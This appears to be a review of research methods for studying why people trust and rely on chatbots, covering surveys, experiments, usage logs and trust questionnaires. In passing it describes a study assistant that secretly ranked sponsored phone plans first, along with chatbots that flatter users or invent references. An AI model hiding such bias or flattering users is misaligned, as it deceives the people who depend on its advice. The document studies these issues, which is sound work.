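# Designing user studies of why people trust and rely on conversational AI

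## What trust, reliance and competence mean in studies of chatbots

User studies of conversational AI examine whether people believe the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether they act on them, and why. The field grew out of older research on autopilots, factory controllers and statistical forecasts, and took most of its vocabulary from that research. Researchers distinguish between several of these terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

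A man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen. The reply is no, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and it lists paracetamol as the usual alternative. He buys paracetamol. Questions like his are common. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey in which 26% of Americans said they ask AI tools about medication side effects or dosage.

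An observer can see the man's question, the chatbot's reply and the purchase, but can't tell from them why he relied on the reply. He may think the chatbot is good at pharmacology. He may doubt it, but not enough to wait twenty minutes on hold for a pharmacist. The reply may have sounded like a patient, well-informed friend. He may ask the chatbot everything out of habit, or he may have had nobody else to ask on a Sunday night.

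Polls suggest that people turn to chatbots for several reasons at once, and that trust in the answers is only one of them. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults and asked those who had used AI for health information why they did. Speed was a major reason for 65%, privacy for 36%, the cost of seeing a provider for 19%, and the lack of a regular provider or an appointment for 18%. Feeling that the information was as reliable as a provider's was a major reason for 18% and at least a minor reason for 65%. These are reasons for asking, and acting on the reply is a further step. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider.

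### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The man with the sore back meets these conditions. He wants pain relief without a bleed, he cannot tell from the text alone whether the reply is correct, and a wrong reply could make him bleed.

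Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs ("it usually gets medicines right") shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice or adopting it. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated controller but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. With chatbots, asking usually takes little effort and checking is slow, so people can easily rely on an answer they half doubt. KFF found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour when 65% of adults who had entered their own medical information into an AI tool said they were concerned about the privacy of that information.

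Trustworthiness is the property of a system that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observe that writers on AI sometimes use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which hides the possibility that people trust an untrustworthy system or avoid a trustworthy one. They also question whether distrust is simply low trust. A person may use a chatbot daily and check every medication dose it gives, which seems to show considerable trust and distrust at once. The idea that the two can coexist is attractive, but Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested it little.

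Trustworthiness covers more than accuracy. Lee and See name three things a person may base trust on: performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most chatbot experiments focus on performance because researchers can score it. If a chatbot answers 100 questions about drug interactions and 80 answers match a pharmacist's reference, its actual competence on that task is 80%. If a user expects 95 correct answers, its perceived competence is 95%, and the user overestimates it by 15 percentage points.

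Calibration is the match between a user's confidence in a chatbot's answers and how often those answers are right. When a well-calibrated user rates a batch of answers as 80% likely to be right, about 80% of them are. But if 80 of 100 answers are right, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which 20 are wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability.

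People over-rely on a system when they follow it although it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it although it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. In one of Lee and See's examples of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers can count either error only on questions with known answers, and the formulas for counting them differ in important ways.

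### Warranted trust, and why it needs a risk

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. They imagine a tool with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often occur together, but the interface doesn't make the predictions more accurate. A user who trusts the tool because of its interface would keep trusting it if someone replaced the model with a worse one.

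Unwarranted trust can therefore still turn out well. If the man believes an accurate chatbot because it writes well, he gets the right answer about ibuprofen. His trust becomes a problem only when he uses a chatbot that writes equally well but is less accurate.

The definition suggests a test, which Jacovi and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
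3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted, but trust can respond to a change in quality only if the user can notice it. A user who asks one question and never learns the correct answer cannot tell a good chatbot from a degraded one, so his trust will stay the same even if it is based on months of accurate replies. A researcher who finds no change in trust therefore has to show that participants had evidence of the drop in quality.

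Jacovi and colleagues' other demand, that the user must have something at risk, is harder to meet. Without risk, they argue, there is no trust to measure. The user must see some outcome as both undesirable and possible, and must depend on the system to some degree. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. To show how often researchers miss this, Jacovi and colleagues reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models. Only two or three involved both a task that took enough work for a person to need help and a consequence worth worrying about.

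By that standard, a volunteer who answers trivia for a flat fee and then rates his trust from 1 to 7 is probably reporting perceived competence. Experimenters usually respond by putting money at stake. For example, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants a dollar for each sufficiently accurate forecast. Missing out on a dollar counts as a loss, so this formally meets the standard. But such studies don't show whether people who are careless with a dollar would be equally careless with a drug like warfarin, and testing that directly would be unethical.

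### What each reason for relying predicts

Several of the rival reasons for trusting or relying on a chatbot have little to do with its competence. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) name four features of chatbots that build trust without showing that it is deserved: fluent language, human-like cues such as expressions of empathy, prompt and consistent responses, and ease of use. They argue from earlier literature and present no new data, so the list is best read as a set of hypotheses. People may also rely on a chatbot out of habit or because they have no alternative.

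Researchers can test these reasons by making the system worse without changing its presentation, or by changing only what users hear about it. Users should react differently to these two changes depending on which reason applies.

| Reason for relying | If the system gets worse | If only its description changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in competence | Reliance falls once the user sees or hears of errors | Reliance moves with the description |
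| Saved effort | Little change until errors cost more than checking | Little change |
| Social cues | Little change while the manner stays the same | Little change for a new accuracy figure; some if the system now seems more or less human |
| Habit | No change at first, then a slow decline | Little or none, since the user no longer weighs the choice |
| No alternative | No change until the answers are worse than nothing | Little or none |

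Belief in competence differs clearly from the other reasons in both columns. Saved effort, habit and the lack of an alternative look nearly alike, and varying accuracy or labels will not distinguish them. Each needs its own intervention. If the reason is saved effort, a one-click link to a drug reference should increase checking. If the man had nobody else to ask, access to a free pharmacist by phone should make him rely on the chatbot less. A redesigned screen that breaks the routine should reduce reliance that comes from habit, but not reliance that comes from the other two reasons.

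Social cues raise a different problem because they may work by making people believe the system is competent. A reader who takes smooth prose as a sign of knowledge believes the system is competent, but on poor evidence. To detect this, a study has to vary the style of the answers and then ask people how often they think the answers are right.

### How the basic experiments work

In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Use may build trust, or more trusting people may be more likely to take up chatbots. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a poll, but they can test whether use builds trust by randomly assigning people to different versions of the experience. The groups then start out alike on average in age, temperament and prior opinion,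 so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the version.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 361 participants played admissions officers forecasting how well real business-school students had done. They were randomly assigned to four groups. One group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time, another made its own forecasts with the same feedback, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus.

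In a between-subjects comparison, each person experiences one condition, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects comparison, each person experiences every condition. This cancels out stable differences between people and so requires fewer participants, but the conditions people have already seen affect how they respond to later ones. Someone who has just caught one chatbot in an error will be warier of the next, and someone who sees two labels in a row may guess what the study is testing. Varying the order spreads these effects evenly across conditions but does not remove them.

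The judge-advisor design combines the two. The participant, in the role of judge, answers a question alone. Advice then appears. The participant answers again, free to keep the first answer, move towards the advice or adopt it outright. The first answer matters because without it a researcher cannot tell a person who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it. For numerical questions, the usual measure is weight on advice:

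weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the design to isolate the effect of a label. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and asked again. They told some participants that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because averaging earlier guesses is a simple algorithm. Mean weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would change the guess to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. Only the label differed, so it caused the gap, but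 the result doesn't show what people inferred from it.

Weight on advice measures how far people move toward the advice, but not whether they were right to move. The true weight was 164 pounds, so more movement was better here. If the advice had been 200 pounds, the same score of 0.45 would have been over-reliance. The design also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may give them something to defend. The man with the sore back asked because he did not know, so he had no first answer to defend.

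### Three findings from before chatbots

Three findings from earlier research on machine advice conflict less than they seem to. Automation bias, a concern that arose largely in aviation, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. Algorithm aversion is Dietvorst and colleagues' term for the reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms people. Their participants were less likely to bet on a model after seeing it forecast, and therefore err. In three of the four studies that varied this experience, this held even among those who had seen the model beat the human. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference, which Logg and colleagues found when they varied the label on the advice. They point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than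 the human. The original aversion was a reaction to visible mistakes, but later writers cited it as a general dislike of machines.

Meta-analyses have not settled whether people favour or avoid AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which they consider strongly dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, described by MIT Sloan and covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, found that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task needs no personalization. This is consistent with people relying on AI because they believe it is competent. However, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting, so the evidence depends on their guesses about what participants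 believed.

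## Asking users why they trust ChatGPT

The coders in that meta-analysis had to guess what participants believed about AI. Researchers can also ask people directly, using closed questions with a fixed set of answers or open questions that people answer in their own words. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) gave a questionnaire to 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and held longer interviews with four of them.

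### The Edinburgh questionnaire

The students volunteered after seeing course announcements and social media posts. Two thirds of them (77) studied computer science, so they probably knew more about language models than most students. They rated their overall trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5, and rated statements on seven dimensions: expertise, predictability, transparency, human-likeness, ease of use, reputation and risk. A high score on risk meant the student thought ChatGPT behaved ethically.

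Bouyzourn and Birch then compared groups of students. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Groups compared | Mean trust | p | Dimensions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT more than once a week / less often | 3.43 / 2.85 | .001 | Expertise, predictability, transparency, ease of use, risk |
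| Say they understand how language models work / don't or are unsure | 3.06 / 3.35 | .049 | None |
| High / low to moderate familiarity with language models | 3.21 / 3.25 | .868 | None |

Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students who understand the technology trust it less because they know its limits. The evidence is thin. The p-value barely meets the significance threshold in a study with dozens of comparisons, and the researchers didn't test what the students understood. If knowing ChatGPT's flaws had lowered their trust, they should also have rated its expertise lower, but they didn't.

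Expertise had the strongest correlation with overall trust of the seven dimensions (0.55). Bouyzourn and Birch also ran a regression, which estimates each dimension's link with trust while holding the others constant, and only expertise and risk remained significant. This is consistent with people trusting ChatGPT because they think it is competent, but "ChatGPT is an expert" and "I trust ChatGPT" may be two ways of expressing the same opinion, in which case one doesn't explain the other.

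Students trusted ChatGPT least for finding references (2.19 out of 5), yet of the eleven tasks, trust on this one correlated most strongly with overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch see this correlation as automation bias, since ChatGPT was known for inventing citations. But the low score suggests that most students were aware of the problem, and the study didn't ask them to accept or reject actual references.

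### Human-likeness in the survey and in the interviews

In the survey, students' ratings of how human-like ChatGPT was did not correlate significantly with trust (correlation of 0.135, p = .150). The interviewees, however, had strong feelings about it. Ella, a languages student, said of ChatGPT's attempts to seem human, "I feel like I'm being tricked". Fernanda called it "absolutely terrifying" compared with the clumsy Siri. Tom, a computer science student, sometimes liked the conversational tone but found the writing robotic.

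These results are compatible. If a human-like manner makes some people trust ChatGPT more and others less, the effects cancel out and the correlation is close to zero. The survey also measured how human-like students thought ChatGPT was, while Ella described how she felt about it. With only 115 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.3.

Four volunteers can't show how common Ella's reaction is. Bouyzourn and Birch could have found out by interviewing first and then asking all 115 students whether a human-like reply makes them trust ChatGPT more, less or neither. Or they could have used the survey to choose interviewees, such as students who rated ChatGPT as very human-like but didn't trust it. Only an experiment that varies the chatbot's manner could detect people who trust it more when it is friendly but don't notice that they do.

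### Whether use builds trust

As in KFF's poll, the link between use and trust could run either way. Bouyzourn and Birch think good experiences build trust, but acknowledge that trust may also lead to use.

If students who trust ChatGPT more also use it more, that could produce the whole gap, even if using it has no effect on trust. In a hypothetical group of 100 students whose trust never changes, 50 rate their trust at 4 and 50 at 2. If 35 of the trusting students and 20 of the sceptics use ChatGPT often, frequent users will average 3.3 and the others 2.7. That gap is about as large as the one in Edinburgh.

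A positive view of AI could also raise both use and trust. Students who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive had a mean trust of 3.55, compared with 3.02 for those who saw both good and bad effects, and the first group may use every new AI tool more. Frequent users are also self-selected, since people who tried ChatGPT, got bad answers and gave up are not among them.

The interviews offer some evidence that experience with ChatGPT can raise or lower people's trust in it. Tom said that his trust grew as he checked answers and found them accurate or nearly so. Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, lost trust when he looked up references and found that they didn't exist. Both students were relying on memory, though. Short of a randomised experiment, researchers would learn more about whether the experience or the change in trust came first by questioning the same people several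 times.

### What users wrote about hallucinations

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements in a language model's output. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, how these errors affected them, using 11 open questions and four multiple-choice ones. About half of the users (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Of the users, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never.

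Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% for cases where the answer had to be correct. These figures make no sense as estimates of competence, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on what the reader needs it for. The participant was probably describing how willing they were to rely on the answer. People don't separate trust, reliance and perceived competence the way researchers do, so researchers have to make those distinctions when they analyse the answers.

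Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the situation. But they didn't compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, so they can't tell whether people adjust it correctly. Some participants also contradicted themselves, claiming to verify everything but admitting that they accepted summaries unchecked. The survey included an example of a hallucination, which affected some of the responses. After seeing it, one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Part of the reported loss of trust may therefore have happened during the survey.

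### How researchers turn open answers into motives

Researchers code open answers so that they can count the reasons users give. One person reads the answers and labels each reason, for example "quicker than Google" or "no waiting on hold". They group similar labels into categories such as "saves time", define each category in a codebook, then reread all the answers and assign categories to them. A second person codes the same answers independently. If the two often disagree, the definitions are too vague.

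The percentage of answers on which coders agree can be misleading when a motive is rare. Suppose two coders look for embarrassment in 100 answers. Each finds it in 10, but only 5 of these are the same. They still agree on 90 answers, mostly because both saw no embarrassment there. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

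Two coders who each said yes to a random 10% of answers would agree on 82% of all answers (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*In 'Private, Secure & Conversational' FinBots We Trust* (Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues, 2021) asked 410 people to read a description of a bank's chatbot and name the features that helped them trust it. They named privacy and security most often. The description had mentioned both, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read, although they also named these two most often when asked what else would help. The kappas of 0.96 and 0.90 show that two coders understood the answers in the same way, but the answers may still not be people's real reasons.

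Ryser and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders. One author coded the answers and another checked the codes, which is a weaker test than having both code independently, because it is easier to accept a label than to arrive at the same one alone. Other researchers reject agreement figures on principle. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software engineering students using reflexive thematic analysis, a method that treats the researcher's own experience as a resource. Only one person coded the material, because they would expect a second analyst to produce a different account. This is reasonable for describing what it is like to depend on AI, but anyone who wants to report that 30% of users named a certain motive needs a count that others can reproduce.

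### Stated motives and usage logs

Researchers were surveying people and coding their reasons for using chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Most of these surveys draw on uses and gratifications theory, which came from research on traditional media and assumes people actively choose the medium that best meets their needs. In *Why people use chatbots* (2017), Brandtzaeg and Følstad asked Americans for their main reason for using chatbots. They excluded 155 of the 301 respondents because their answers suggested they were thinking of ordinary messaging apps. Of the remaining 146, 68% named productivity, meaning quick and easy help or information. Entertainment, social reasons and curiosity were much less common.

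In *Why do people use ChatGPT?* (2024), Skjuve and colleagues repeated the exercise with 197 early users in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. Productivity was again the most common reason (55%), followed by novelty (51%), fun (20%), creative work (18%), learning (17%) and social interaction or support (9%). The novelty figure is surely out of date.

These surveys ask why people use chatbots, not why they believe them. "Productivity" can include both believing that a chatbot is competent and saving effort. For example, one of Skjuve and colleagues' respondents wrote that ChatGPT did an assistant's work "much faster, more accurately". Closed questions can separate these reasons. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a survey that asked people whether they agreed that fact-checking takes too long, that they don't know how to verify answers, and that they assume answers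 are accurate unless proven otherwise.

Usage logs don't depend on users' memory. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. They estimated that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither. They left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training, so the sample may lack the most private questions.

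Logs and surveys can give very different impressions of how people use ChatGPT. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 71% of 300 users said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. The samples and definitions differ, and the survey counts people while the logs count messages. Someone who sends one study question and twenty recipe requests each week still counts as a learner in a survey.

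Logs don't show motives either. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe what users intend. The man on warfarin would appear in their data as one request for advice, whether he asked because he trusted ChatGPT or because he couldn't reach a pharmacist. The data also wouldn't show that he bought paracetamol.

### How well people know their own behaviour

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared people's memory of how they used AI with their chat histories. The researchers listed eight roles, such as making a decision for the user or laying out the options, and asked 52 people which one they gave AI most often in personal matters. A language model classified the 140,834 messages in their chat histories. Only 12 of the 52 named their most frequent role correctly, when random guessing would produce six or seven correct answers. Participants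 as a group ranked decision-making third, but it was the most common role in the logs.

Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier, which agreed with human coders on only 72–74% of test messages. But 92% of participants agreed that their results were accurate after seeing them. The sample was also far from typical, since 932 people started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. People who share their chats can differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their logs were more often single and told the chatbots more about themselves than users who didn't.

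If people misremember what they asked, their explanations of why they asked may be even less reliable. Students in Cassee and colleagues' study repeatedly denied letting AI make design decisions. But when asked for examples, one described using it to find out which files the system needed and what to put in them, decisions that largely determine the design.

Researchers can reduce memory errors by asking sooner. In a diary study, people note their reasons soon after each use. The man with the sore back might write "pharmacy closed" on Sunday night, but tick "I trust its answers" in a questionnaire a month later. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they use the chatbot. Both methods may change the behaviour they record, because someone who has to explain why he believes an answer may decide to check it. Cheng and colleagues instead showed people their own usage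 before asking for their reactions. Some then gave reasons such as self-doubt or feeling overwhelmed by decisions. These may be real motives, or explanations that people made up on the spot for a surprising result.

### Reasons that only open questions reveal

Participants can now use a chatbot to answer open questions, so a researcher studying why people trust chatbots could end up analysing text that a chatbot wrote. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of participants from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk said they had used AI to fill in the survey, compared with none of those from the recruitment site Prolific.

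The best argument for open questions is that they can reveal motives researchers haven't thought of. Cassee and colleagues asked closed questions about time saved, learning and the effort of checking, but learned only from open answers and focus groups that some students had stopped judging AI's work altogether. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants reported relying on gut feeling to spot false answers.

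One of Brandtzaeg and Følstad's respondents liked chatbots because "you won't feel stupid asking important questions". Researchers listing reasons for relying on a chatbot could easily overlook embarrassment, but they can test it once someone mentions it. If the man on warfarin is embarrassed to ask a pharmacist, an anonymous text service should make him rely on the chatbot less, while a shorter wait on the phone should make little difference.

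## Testing the most widely used trust questionnaire on AI

Answers to open questions are hard to compare between studies, so most researchers who measure trust in AI use questionnaires with fixed statements. The most popular one was developed over twenty years before ChatGPT. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues described its development in a 1998 report to the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and published a journal version in 2000.

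People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites (correlations of −.95 and −.96) and treated them as two ends of one scale. Researchers who accept this view reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve into a single trust score. Others report trust and distrust separately.

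The questionnaire has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words and didn't report how they turned them into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings. Researchers still borrow from it, though. For example, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which is about chatbots that flatter their users, used three of its statements to measure trust.

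### Showing people good and bad AI

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 US residents. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system, chosen at random, worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk and didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the twelve statements, with "AI" in place of "system".

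| Video | Mean trust | Mean distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Inaccurate chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Safe car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Dangerous car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

### Why internal consistency is not enough

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what researchers want to measure. The usual check on reliability is internal consistency: whether people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. Researchers express it as Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised ratings is

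alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of .94 for the trust statements and .88 for the distrust statements, both high.

A high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures trust, since five ways of saying "I enjoy chatting with it" would also produce one. It also doesn't show that the statements measure only one thing. Suppose the seven trust statements all correlate at .8 with each other, and the five distrust statements do too, but no trust statement correlates with any distrust statement. The average correlation across all 66 pairs is then .38, and alpha for the full questionnaire is .88. Most researchers would call that alpha good, although the total score mixes two unrelated opinions.

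The videos provide a stronger test because Scharowski and colleagues knew which systems deserved more trust. If the scores had been the same for the accurate and inaccurate chatbots, the questionnaire would have failed, whatever its alpha. But whether the AI worked well explained 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores.

But the test was easy, and a single question about how much people liked the AI would probably have passed it too. Researchers often want to compare chatbots that are right 80% and 90% of the time, and this experiment doesn't show that the questionnaire can detect such a difference. The participants also only watched videos, and they rated the risk in the accurate chatbot's video at 8 out of 100, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard there was hardly any trust to measure.

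### One factor or two

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many separate opinions lie behind a set of ratings. If people who call a chatbot reliable also tend to call it dependable, one opinion, or factor, may explain both answers. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which statements belong to which factor, then calculate how closely the correlations this model predicts match those in the ratings.

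Scharowski and colleagues compared a model with a single trust factor to one with separate factors for trust and distrust. They used three measures of fit:

- CFI compares the model with one in which the statements are unrelated, and should be at least .95. It rose from .887 with one factor to .952 with two.
- SRMR is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations, and should be at most .08. It fell from .085 to .051.
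- RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and should be below .06. It fell from .157 to .103.

The single factor failed on all three. Two factors fitted much better, but still missed the RMSEA threshold by a wide margin.

Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, much weaker than the −.95 that Jian and colleagues had reported. Even −.70 overstates how opposite they are, because the good videos both raised trust and lowered distrust. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video.

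McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but kept the single score, partly because alpha for all twelve statements was .94. As the example above shows, a high alpha is weak evidence for a single factor.

But finding two factors doesn't prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The distrust statements are all negative and the trust statements all positive. Some people misread negative statements or agree with almost everything, and this alone can produce two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that trust and distrust also relate differently to emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. However, people who give high ratings to everything would produce a similar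 pattern.

The statements also differ in content, as several distrust statements concern the system's intentions ("deceptive", "underhanded"), while most trust statements concern its performance. The two factors could therefore be competence and goodwill. However, "The system has integrity" grouped with the performance statements in McGrath and colleagues' data, which counts against this interpretation.

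Researchers could test this by adding negative statements about performance, such as "The AI often gets things wrong". If these grouped with "reliable", the two factors would probably be competence and goodwill. If they grouped with "deceptive", that would count against the goodwill explanation, but the cause of the split could still be either the negative wording or a separate attitude of distrust.

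### Two users with the same score

Whatever causes the two factors, a single score can hide large differences between people. Suppose the man on warfarin has found his chatbot useful for years but once caught it getting a dose wrong, so he gives all twelve statements a 6. His neighbour opened a chatbot for the first time yesterday and has no strong opinion, so she gives six trust statements a 3, the seventh a 4, and all the distrust statements a 2.

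| User | Mean trust | Mean distrust | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man on warfarin | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Neighbour | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

One respondent will probably use the chatbot often and check its answers on medicines, but we can't predict what the other will do. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the trust and distrust statements separately and not to reverse any ratings.

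The man's answers may reflect separate opinions about two tasks. As an example of high trust combined with high distrust, Scharowski and colleagues describe a user who relies on a chatbot for poems but double-checks its scientific references. If a questionnaire asked about each task separately, this user might report high trust and low distrust for poems and the reverse for references, so a single score per task would lose much less information. Kopka and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, limited their questionnaire to health advice and still recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

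### Questionnaires written for language models

Jian and colleagues' statements don't cover feelings of friendship towards a system, which matter more when the system can hold a conversation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, collected 63 statements from older questionnaires and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the US, cut the list to 22 statements, and tested the result on another 1,426 people. They found four factors:

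- competence trust ("The AI is reliable")
- affective trust ("AI is my close friend")
- benevolence and integrity (for example, believing that AI would want to listen)
- perceived risk ("The AI is deceptive").

The main addition is affective trust, which separates people who think a chatbot is accurate from people who feel close to it. Perceived risk is less new, since four of its five statements are Jian and colleagues' distrust statements with "AI" in place of "system". All five are negative, so the wording problem remains.

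Sun and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. More than half (53.7%) had high scores on all three kinds of trust and saw little risk. Another 6.0% thought AI was competent but didn't feel close to it. Only 3.7%, about 53 people, combined high trust with high perceived risk, like the man on warfarin, and some of them may have agreed with every statement in the questionnaire. So people seem to rarely combine strong trust with strong distrust, at least when they rate AI in general.

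De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a much shorter questionnaire, the Trust-in-LLMs Index, in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. They surveyed 1,000 Americans but based the factor analysis on the 521 who had used a language model. They kept six of the eight original statements, grouped into two factors they called closeness and reliance. The two-factor model fitted very well (CFI of .995), but the factors correlated at .94, so they are almost indistinguishable.

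The "reliance" statements also measure opinions, not behaviour. One is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreeing raises the trust score, although someone who insists on having the last word is relying less on the model. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the first half. They also dropped the one statement that mentioned hallucinations, because it was linked to both factors. This made the factors easier to separate statistically, but removed the questionnaire's most direct statement about accuracy.

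The ten-statement questionnaire in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem. Three statements begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then name an improvement, such as providing sources. A devoted user and a sceptic could both agree with these statements, so they measure what people want from AI rather than how much they trust it, yet the overall trust score includes them. Among the 934 people surveyed, those who agreed more with these three statements used AI less often, after controlling for the questionnaire's other two dimensions.

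### Separating competence from goodwill

McGrath and colleagues' experiments show why researchers need to ask about competence and goodwill separately. Participants read about an AI assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In one experiment, an incompetent version had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. In another, a biased version had listed sponsored plans first without saying so. On a three-statement version of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, the incompetent assistant scored 2.66 and the biased one 2.92.

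The two assistants have nearly the same scores for different reasons. More accurate data on reception would help the first assistant but not the second. Similarly, someone who suspects a chatbot of promoting advertisers might believe what it says about drug interactions but not about which brand of paracetamol to buy.

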